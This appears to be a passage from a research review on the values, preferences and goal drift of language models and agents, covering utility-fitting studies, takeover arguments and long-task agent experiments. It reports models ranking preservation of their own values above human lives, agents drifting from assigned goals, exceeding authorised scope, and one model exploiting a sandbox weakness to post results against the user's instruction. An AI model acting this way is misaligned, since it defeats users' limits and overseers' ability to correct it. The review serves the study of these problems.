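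These results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o, because the three models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, not from repeated rounds of their own users' ratings. They suggest that a model will remain sycophantic if its developer stops using ratings but keeps the same example responses, which the developer's own staff select. Yang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and add that developers tend to gain from the extra engagement that sycophancy brings while users bear most of the risk.

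## Language models whose measured values depend on the task

A sycophantic chatbot changes its answers to suit the user. Researchers have also tried to measure a model's preferences when it doesn't know the user's opinion, by offering it pairs of outcomes and recording which one it picks. If its choices are consistent enough, a single utility function can describe them. But that function may not describe the choices the model makes as part of a different task.

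### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to select the ones likely to be most informative.

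They then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the chance that x beats y is

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that x has a mean of 1 and y has a mean of 0. If each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and x wins 84 percent of the time. If each has a variance of 2, the fraction is 0.5 and x wins only 69 percent of the time. Fitting searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way, but it uses a slightly different curve and doesn't give each outcome its own variance.

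The procedure produces utilities even for a model that answers at random, so the test is whether those utilities predict choices that the researchers held back. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that its choices reveal stable preferences, so researchers have to test for this. For example, a model indifferent between A and B, with no bias towards the first option, should give each label half the probability.

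Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and found that fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, but the rate was below 1 percent for the largest models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

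Some of the utilities were disturbing. The fitted utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these trade-offs by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, then finding how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. They conclude that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense". They also propose changing the utilities directly, for instance by training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

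The fitted utilities remained stable under translation into seven languages, changes of wording and the addition of unrelated text, but none of these checks changed the model's task.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context. They told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and asked it to choose between two options as part of that task. A fifth, neutral context contained only the question. The model could reason briefly before answering. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, and repeated the experiments without the reasoning to check that the main patterns remained.

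In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits in five contexts. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published figures. Comparing each pair of contexts for every trait and model gave 300 comparisons. The models' choices differed significantly in 111 of these (37 percent). Chance alone would produce about 15 significant differences at the 5 percent threshold the researchers used.

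In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 percent). Smaller changes did so less often. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10 percent). Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, did so in 8 of 150 (5 percent), the rate expected from chance alone.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues studied, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and the AI system's own shutdown. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context. The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means an identical order). Nuclear war, for example, stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed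 rank significantly between at least two contexts.

| Model | Country comparisons that differed (of 60) | Outcome ranks that differed | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 3.68× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context by all three measures, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity increases with capability, though five models is a small sample for establishing a trend. Such a trend would not necessarily contradict the finding that coherence rises with scale, because a more capable model may rank options consistently within each task and also be better at recognizing which task it is doing.

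The last column covers exchange rates, the researchers' term for one outcome's fitted utility divided by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they compared the largest exchange rate across the five contexts with the smallest. For the median pair, averaged over the five models, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure partly reflects noise, since the largest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. Exchange rates in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

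These ratios also can't be read as prices unless utility is proportional to money. Trhlik and colleagues write that the money a model treats as equal to one life can nearly double between contexts, because the ratio between the utility of a life and that of a large sum of money varies by a factor of 1.89 at the median. Suppose instead that utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, like the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to other goods, and that one dollar has a utility of zero. If a life is worth a million dollars in one context and its utility is 1.89 times as high in another, it is worth about 220 billion dollars there. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the fitted utilities change between contexts than of how much any trade-off changes.

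Changes in rank can be measured without such a conversion. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing edits to an AI system's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. Rankings of animals and human lives were among the least stable in the experiment, and rankings of world events were the most stable.

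### What the shifts may mean

All five models ranked countries in the Global South higher than usual when writing a vlog, and countries in the Global North higher than usual in the neutral context. Comparisons involving Reddit produced rank shifts 39 percent larger than other comparisons did. The neutral context, which resembles the baseline used in earlier studies, was one of the more unusual contexts. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North, which may be partly because the audit asked its questions without a task.

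A researcher who pools choices from several contexts can miss such a pattern. Suppose a model prefers x to y 80 percent of the time in news articles and 20 percent of the time in vlogs. With equal numbers of each, x wins half of the choices, and the Thurstonian model gives x and y the same mean. The model looks indifferent although it has a clear preference in each context. The same error occurs when a reward model treats disagreement between groups of annotators as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also argues against a single ranking. In its experiments, models had to compare every pair of items in sets that included jokes and moral dilemmas, and several underlying orderings predicted their choices better than one.

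However, a different choice doesn't always mean a different preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about which country has the higher life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, even though the question is factual. The model may have recalled the figures less carefully in some contexts. A model may also expect the same choice to have different consequences in different contexts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models playing games, separates the utility of outcomes from the value of actions. An action's value depends on what the player expects its partner to do, so it can change while the player's preferences stay fixed.

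The model may instead be inferring what the user wants to publish. A ghostwriter can praise a country in a travel vlog and criticize it in a newspaper without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences, and they say their conclusion holds whatever the cause. That seems right for predicting what a model will do in a given task. The cause matters more for knowing whether the model has one set of values that it would act on if it could choose its own tasks.

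### Preferences that do not affect effort

Even a stable ranking may have little effect outside the experiment that measured it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values models state with the values their choices reveal. It first ranks 16 values by asking a model which of two matters more in the abstract, then ranks them again by how often the model acts on them in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. It examines how the way of asking affects the gap between the two rankings.

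Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes that they rank highly. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. In each prompt, they told the model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from a terminal illness. They paired prompts offering an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking with prompts offering one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the results without seeing the offered outcomes.

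The panel preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant effect in the expected direction. Offering outcomes with a larger difference in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason first on the essays.

The models could do better work when the prompt gave them other reasons to. An appeal stressing the importance of the competition improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the panel preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" had a smaller effect, at 61.2 percent. The purpose of the prize also had some effect. When winning would have funded something harmful, the panel preferred the work over work done with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time, even after the researchers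 removed outright refusals.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports this for the quality of writing. But an agent can do harm by choosing one action over another, without trying harder than usual, and the utilities describe choices between outcomes. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

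### The case that shifting values make AI less single-minded

A well-known argument for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI assumes that the system maximises one fixed utility function. If this function differs even slightly from what people want, people will eventually get in the system's way. Almost any goal also gives the system reasons to gather resources, avoid being switched off and protect the goal from change. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

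Critics of the argument reply that real AI agents will have contextual utility functions u(x, c), so what an agent wants will depend on its situation. They claim that its wants will change as it acts, so it may abandon a harmful plan halfway or even undo it. Merely wanting several things would not have this effect, because an agent that always wants paperclips and staples is as relentless as one that always wants only paperclips.

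The critics support this with a counting argument. Suppose there are n outcomes and m contexts, and a utility function gives each outcome one of k values in each context. Then k^n functions ignore the context, out of k^(nm) in total. With three outcomes, two contexts and two values, 8 of the 64 possible functions ignore the context. With the 50 outcomes and five contexts that Trhlik and colleagues used, and still only two values, 2^50 of the 2^250 functions do, which is less than one in 10^60. Neural networks start with random parameters, so the critics expect that a new agent's values will almost certainly depend on context.

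Training may not remove this dependence. Suppose developers reward an agent for getting from A to D by way of B and C. One agent wants to reach D all along and plans the route. Another wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both take the same steps and earn the same reward, so training on that reward can't select for one over the other. The second agent also needs less understanding of long-term consequences, since it only has to react correctly at each point. Once it leaves the route it was trained on, nothing in its training determines what it will want.

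The critics add that as an agent's takeover plan succeeded, its circumstances would become less and less like its training, giving its values more chances to change. Intelligence would not prevent this, because an agent can be very good at getting what it currently wants and still want something else later. On this view, catastrophe remains possible but depends on details that the fixed-goal argument leaves out.

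### Whether the context can go into the outcome

A defender of the fixed-goal argument can count the context as part of the outcome, which makes u(x, c) a fixed function again. An agent that wants paperclips on weekdays and staples at weekends then has one unchanging goal. It benefits all week from steel, factories and staying switched on, so instrumental convergence still applies.

The critics can answer that any behaviour can be redescribed this way. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives the highest score to histories in which it twitches, but calling it a utility maximiser gives no reason to expect it to seize resources. The description has predictive value only if the function is simple enough that people can use it to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has observed. This answer seems correct, and it means that neither side can settle the dispute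 by choosing a notation.

The critics' case depends on how the agent treats future changes in its own values. If it judges the future by what it wants now, it has a reason to prevent those changes, since its later self would work for something else. For example, an agent that wants paperclips on Friday and expects to melt them down for staples on Saturday has a reason to lock the furnace. If the agent instead tries to satisfy its wants in every context, it has a reason to bring about the contexts in which they are easiest to satisfy. Both kinds of agent have reasons to control their surroundings, so the critics' case is strongest for an agent that doesn't foresee the change or doesn't mind it. The critics suggest that an agent might even regard the variation in its wants as part of what it is, and so not want to stop it.

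Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. The larger models rated the loss of strong preferences more negatively. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers say the answers don't show that current models resist such changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason not to assume that models act on preferences expressed this way.

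### What counting leaves out

A more basic weakness of the counting argument is that any forecast depends on which functions training tends to find, and the count contains no information about that. Almost all functions from photographs to labels assign the labels haphazardly, yet training regularly finds functions that recognise cats, because it doesn't draw at random from all possible functions. Setting a network's parameters at random also makes some functions more likely than others.

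In the deployment-context study, Trhlik and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. If a model's utilities were drawn independently for each context, the correlation would be about 0. The counting argument can therefore be very misleading. It correctly implies that a model's values will not be exactly the same everywhere, but it gives no reason to expect them to differ much. Defenders of the argument could fairly object that the study compared five ordinary writing tasks, and that easy comparisons, such as nuclear war against a cure for Alzheimer's disease, account for much of the agreement. Their prediction concerns unfamiliar situations, where there is much less evidence for either side.

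The example of the two agents is the critics' better argument because it does not depend on counting. It is most convincing when there is only one route to learn. An agent trained on thousands of different routes to D, some of them blocked, would need a separate want for every position on every route, whereas an agent that wants D and can plan needs only a map. Varied training may therefore favour stable goals. Developers also reward agents for finishing long tasks, which encourages them to persist within a task, although they still sometimes depart from an assigned goal before they finish. Such rewards do not require an agent to want the same things in its next task.

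### How long a harmful goal has to last

A goal can cause harm even if an agent holds it only briefly. An agent could delete a hospital's records in minutes, and a later change in its goals wouldn't restore them. Critics are right that longer plans are more vulnerable to changing values. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of keeping its goal at each step, it has a 35 percent chance of keeping it for ten steps and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of keeping it for a hundred.

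But companies run many copies of the same model. If 100,000 copies each began such a hundred-step plan, and their goals changed independently, the chance that at least one copy kept its goal to the end would be 93 percent. The goals may not change independently, but that does not clearly help the critics. A function u(x, c) gives the same values whenever the same context recurs, so every copy working on a similar task may pursue the same harmful goal at the same time. A new copy could also continue an earlier copy's plan from its notes, if the notes recreate the context in which the goal arose.

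The critics are still partly right that changing values make an AI takeover less certain than the fixed-goal argument claims. A takeover would presumably require many steps against active opposition, and copies of the model in other contexts might have different goals and interfere. Changing values offer much less protection against harms that need only a few steps.

### What happens to safety tests

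Shifting values also weaken the evidence that a system is safe. When a model's values depend on context, a good test result covers only the contexts tested, whereas a fixed utility function could be measured in one context and relied on in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always ranked saving a life above protecting an AI system's values in news articles, Reddit posts and plain questions, but not always in the school essay and the vlog. A developer who tested only the first three would have missed the exceptions.

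This also applies to bad results, which is a point in the critics' favour. GPT-4o's low valuation of American lives came from questions with no surrounding task, so it may not describe how the model would choose while planning a vaccination programme. A company still couldn't assume that the model would do better on that task. Trhlik and colleagues recommend that researchers report the context along with any claim about a model's values, and either limit the claim to that context or measure how much the values vary across contexts.

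Developers have to test more contexts to find a harmful preference that appears rarely. If it appears in 1 percent of the contexts that users create, a developer who samples 300 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding it. If it appears in 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 for the same chance. Before release, she also has to guess which contexts users will create, and a model that detects a test may show different preferences than it would in real use.

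## Agents that lose their assigned goal during long tasks

A language-model agent calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. It usually receives its goal once, in a system prompt, which contains the developer's or company's standing instructions and comes before all other text. Everything the agent later reads and writes is added to the same text, called its context, and may gradually lead it away from the goal. This is called goal drift. An agent that misunderstood the goal from the start has not drifted, although the damage may look the same.

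### A simulated fund manager

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tests agents that manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and news, looks up the available stocks, and buys or sells. No stock suits both goals, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

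In the pressure setting, the agent also receives messages that favour the other goal, though none instructs it to change its goal. Stakeholders complain by email, news articles describe more successful rivals, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. If the agent gives in, more articles praise its new strategy.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure. If the agent puts 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2. The researchers averaged the score over 20 pairs of runs for each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

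With a prompt that only stated the goal, agents assigned to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, and agents assigned to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other goal completely, nearly eliminated the drift. The most effective messages appealed to qualities that developers train into chatbots, such as helpfulness. For example, one included the argument that higher returns would help pension funds.

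Arike and colleagues also tested whether an agent can pursue something as a means to an end and then stop. In this goal-switching setting, the agent must maximise profits until the fund holds 5 billion dollars, then minimise emissions. It has to notice for itself when the fund reaches the target. The agent starts the second phase holding high-emission stocks, so a separate inaction score measures how many of them it fails to sell.

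In 240 such runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It did leave a few stocks unsold in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across models, drift scores were higher for inaction than for purchases.

### A score that allows for recovery

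The score for purchases adds up the whole period, so an agent that goes wrong for ten quarters and then corrects itself still has a high score at the end. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, instead measure the fund's state at each step t:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S_t − M_t)/B_t.

S_t is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M_t is the money in stocks that don't, and B_t is the total budget. If the agent has 80 dollars of a 100-dollar budget in suitable stocks and 20 in others, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 60/100 = 0.2. The score is 0 if the whole budget is in suitable stocks and 1 if it is all in unsuitable ones.

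The score also counts holdings the agent had before its goal changed. Suppose an agent holds $300 of low-emission stocks when its goal changes to profit. If it puts its next $100 into the most profitable stocks and sells nothing, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (100 − 300)/400 = 0.75, although it spent the new money correctly.

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without extended reasoning. They ran each trading experiment with ten random seeds, which determine the available stocks and the messages. When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 quarters, every model except GPT-4o mini showed no or almost no goal drift.

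### Continuing a weaker model's work

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. In this test, each model continued one 30-quarter run by GPT-4o mini for ten more quarters, with the same system prompt and continued pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept going in the wrong direction and generally increased the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it incompletely. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

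These results all come from a single history, and most models varied widely between runs, so small differences between models mean little. But the weakness could matter to a company that uses a cheap model for routine steps and a stronger one to finish the job.

In the goal-switching experiment, the agent had to minimise emissions until they fell below a threshold and then maximise profits. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 quarters and the second lasted ten. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, most newer models detected the change and drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not follow the new goal well.

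In the takeover version, GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and the next ten quarters, and another model then had ten quarters to recover. GPT-5.1 and Gemini with reasoning consistently returned to a score of 0 when the first phase lasted 16 quarters, but only GPT-5.1 did when it lasted 32.

Most of the others knew which phase they were in and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but they kept the old low-emission ones. In one run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two of its holdings prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. The system prompt required it to use all its funds, so Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could equally be poor execution of the right goal. These later runs suggest that asking an agent for its goal is no longer a reliable check for drift, although Arike and colleagues had found that the goals models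 stated at the end closely matched the models' drift scores.

The goal-reversal experiment tested whether models stick to their own earlier behaviour after their goal changes. A model maximised profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change, and let the model continue for ten quarters. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude with reasoning also showed a strong ability to switch, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate. Qwen3-235B and Claude without reasoning consistently kept maximising profits.

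### Clearer prompts and the rank of instructions

Some agents stated the right goal but still scored above zero. Their transcripts suggested that the prompt was ambiguous about whether "budget" included money already invested. Menon and colleagues added a line saying that it did, and compared the two prompts in the takeover after 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-5-mini improved the most, from imperfect to consistent adherence. The other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with the clearer prompt. Ambiguity accounts for some of the measured drift, mostly in GPT-5-mini.

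Another possible explanation is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's messages. A model that respects this ranking might resist drift. To test this, the researchers asked for profits in the system prompt and for low emissions in a user message directly after it, with no other pressure. They counted a run as obeying the system prompt if its average drift over ten quarters was below 0.2.

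| Model | Recovered after 30 quarters of pressure on GPT-4o mini | Recovered after GPT-4o mini's 32-quarter first phase | Adopted the reversed goal | Obeyed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently | Consistently | Yes | In every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Consistently | Not consistently | Yes | In every run |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No | Third most often |
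| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | More often than without reasoning |

Obeying the hierarchy did not predict resistance to drift. The two GPT models did well on both, but Qwen3-235B, which ranked next in obeying the system prompt, was among the worst at recovering from drift. Gemini with reasoning rarely prioritized the system prompt, yet recovered fully after the shorter goal-switching history.

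Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure, goal-switching and takeover experiments in a simulated emergency room, with five seeds each. The agent orders a queue of patients, and its system prompt tells it to put insured patients first regardless of their condition. Critical patients have a 20 percent chance of dying at each step, and the agent receives messages urging it to treat the sickest first. The score is the number of pairs with an uninsured patient ahead of an insured one, divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, the largest number is four, so putting one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones gives a score of 2/4.

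Most newer models drifted little over 45 steps of pressure, except Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning. The models also recovered better than in the trading simulation. After taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had been under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. After taking over a goal-switching run, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. The researchers think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention simulation length and the models' own values as possible causes.

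### Why agents drift

The growing distance from the system prompt explains little of the drift on its own. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase of the goal-switching task with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, except in how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled stocks it should have sold.

A better explanation is that agents copy the pattern of their earlier responses. The researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses in the first phase with random strings. The more random strings an agent had in its context, the worse it performed afterwards. Copying would also explain why a strong prompt works against pressure but not in goal switching. Under pressure, an agent can succeed by repeating what it did in the first quarter, but after a switch it has to act differently from how it has acted so far. Arike and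 colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Menon and colleagues designed the takeover experiments with this explanation in mind, and the results fit it well.

Goal switching was also meant to detect early signs of intrinsification, in which a system comes to treat a means as an end and pursues it permanently. For example, a fund manager told to make money to help the climate might end up pursuing money for its own sake. However, an agent that had adopted profit as its goal would buy the same stocks as one that was copying its earlier purchases, so the purchases wouldn't distinguish the two. Starting again with an empty context would restore the original goal in both cases, because the model's parameters didn't change during these experiments. A means could become a lasting goal only if later training or a stored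 memory preserved it.

An agent's trained values affect the direction of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, along with code containing comments that opposed the rule. They ran each condition ten times on three models. Under a rule to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from zero to 100 percent by the ninth task. The model rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. Grok Code Fast 1 was less protective, and broke a rule to anonymise personal data when comments cited lost accuracy. Values that already differ between deployment contexts can also make an agent drift from its assigned goal within a single task.

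Many agents periodically replace older parts of their context with a summary to save space, and the summary can leave out an instruction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. While the full rule was in the context, no model broke it. After a summary, they broke it 30 percent of the time, ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation but by only 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. Reinserting the rule after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, prevented all violations. Rules in a system prompt that the software never summarises were not affected.

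These causes need different fixes, and a single drift score can't distinguish them. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, separates abandoning a goal from losing track of which object the goal refers to. When he removed the external store that held an agent's plan, abandonment rose from 0 to 100 percent while errors about objects stayed at zero. But the 100 percent figure comes from only two runs of one game, because the score couldn't be calculated for the third run without the store, and none of his agents completed a level. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review, describes the proposed measures of goal drift as early and non-standardised.

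Some changes during a long session do not involve the goal. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real coding sessions to study whether models keep their usual cautious manner. In one long session, 17 of 23 models shifted noticeably, for example by naming a favourite programming language instead of denying that they had preferences. The shift often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. This finding shows a change in how the models answer, but not that they stopped pursuing the user's task.

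Menon and colleagues finished their experiments in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication with models from the second half of the year. The evidence about those models mostly concerns a different failure, in which an agent pursues its task beyond the limits its user set.

### Exceeding an authorised scope

An agent's scope is the set of actions, data and people it may involve in its task. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent had to email performance updates to eligible clients. Only 14 of the 415 people in its records qualified. A manager then sent six messages demanding a larger number, but never permitted the agent to relax the criteria.

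When the system prompt included the criteria, the agent contacted people outside them in 4 of 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 15 runs with only a description of its role as helping with client communications and reporting, and in one run it emailed 220 people. This second result is better described as a misjudged goal than as drift, since the agent never received the limits it broke. Even runs that ended well with the criteria included showed some drift, because the agent widened its search beyond eligible clients in all 15 runs, though it usually went no further.

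A similar effect appears in coding. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which removing the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. But stating the limits is not always enough. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models security tasks that they could complete only by crossing a stated boundary, and they crossed it in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. These rates are an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution. The benchmark measures how often agents choose the goal over the boundary and doesn't test whether they gradually forget the boundary.

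OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the user told it to post its results only to Slack, while the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted on GitHub. It chose wrongly between two conflicting instructions, and the account gives no evidence that it first accepted the Slack restriction and later drifted from it.

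One remark in the same post does suggest drift. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It gives no figures for either claim.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model occasionally went ahead with a project without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before a task was complete, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance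 persistence with staying within scope.

These reports do not show goal drift either. They describe a model that kept pursuing the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorised, which fits a misjudgement of the task's limits better than a loss of the goal. If anything, both OpenAI models held on to their objectives too firmly. The reports also don't indicate whether the model respected its limits early in a task and ignored them later, so it is unclear when the misjudgement began.

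### Firm goals and the ability to correct them

Menon and colleagues warn that agents trained to resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct them or switch them off. They argue that the danger from deception and manipulation is limited because current agents cannot pursue goals steadily over long tasks. That limit would not apply to an agent that acquired a harmful goal and could keep it for weeks.

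The two aims can conflict. Under the strong prompt in the trading simulation, the agent is told to maximise profits and ignore emissions completely. If the fund's owners later object to its emissions, the agent should listen to them, but their email may look just like the messages the prompt was meant to protect against. Saebo and colleagues' pressure included comments from a fictional security reviewer who asked programmers not to put passwords in source code. A good programmer would at least raise the reviewer's concern with whoever wrote the rule.

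The drift scores measure only how closely an agent follows its system prompt, so a lower score is not always better. In the emergency room scenario, an agent with a perfect score makes an uninsured patient with a heart attack wait behind an insured patient with a sprained wrist.

The goal-reversal results show that an agent can be both firm and correctable. GPT-5.1 resisted pressure and recovered from another model's drift, yet changed its goal as soon as the system prompt changed. Qwen3-235B continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes and, in the reversal test, kept following its own outdated strategy. An agent can stay firm without becoming uncorrectable if it accepts goal changes only from the people entitled to make them.

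Somebody has to decide who can change an agent's goal. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt over the user's message in every run of the hierarchy test, so the company that deployed it could change its goal but a user might not be able to. A bank may want this, to prevent customers from rewriting its agent's instructions, but a user who sees her agent deleting the wrong files needs it to stop when she tells it to.

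The goal-reversal test also leaves out the hardest case, in which a model has a chance to prevent the change. The researchers changed the prompt between two steps without warning. An agent that foresees a correction may avoid it, as one of Everitt and colleagues' gridworld agents did, so a model that accepts a new goal once it is in place might still try to stop somebody from changing the old one.

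## Proposals to align AI with something other than present preferences

An agent that accepts new goals only from the person entitled to set them still can't choose between Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food and her later request for fast food, because both came from her. Researchers have proposed four things an assistant could go by other than its user's present preferences: the norms of its role, limits on how far it may change her, the changing norms of her society, and how she came to change her mind. Someone would have to measure each of these, which would introduce a new proxy.

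### The norms of a good assistant

An assistant could serve the preferences its user would have if she were better informed, by correcting her false beliefs and acting on what she then wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It fails when preferences change through drift, an act of will or a life-changing experience, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

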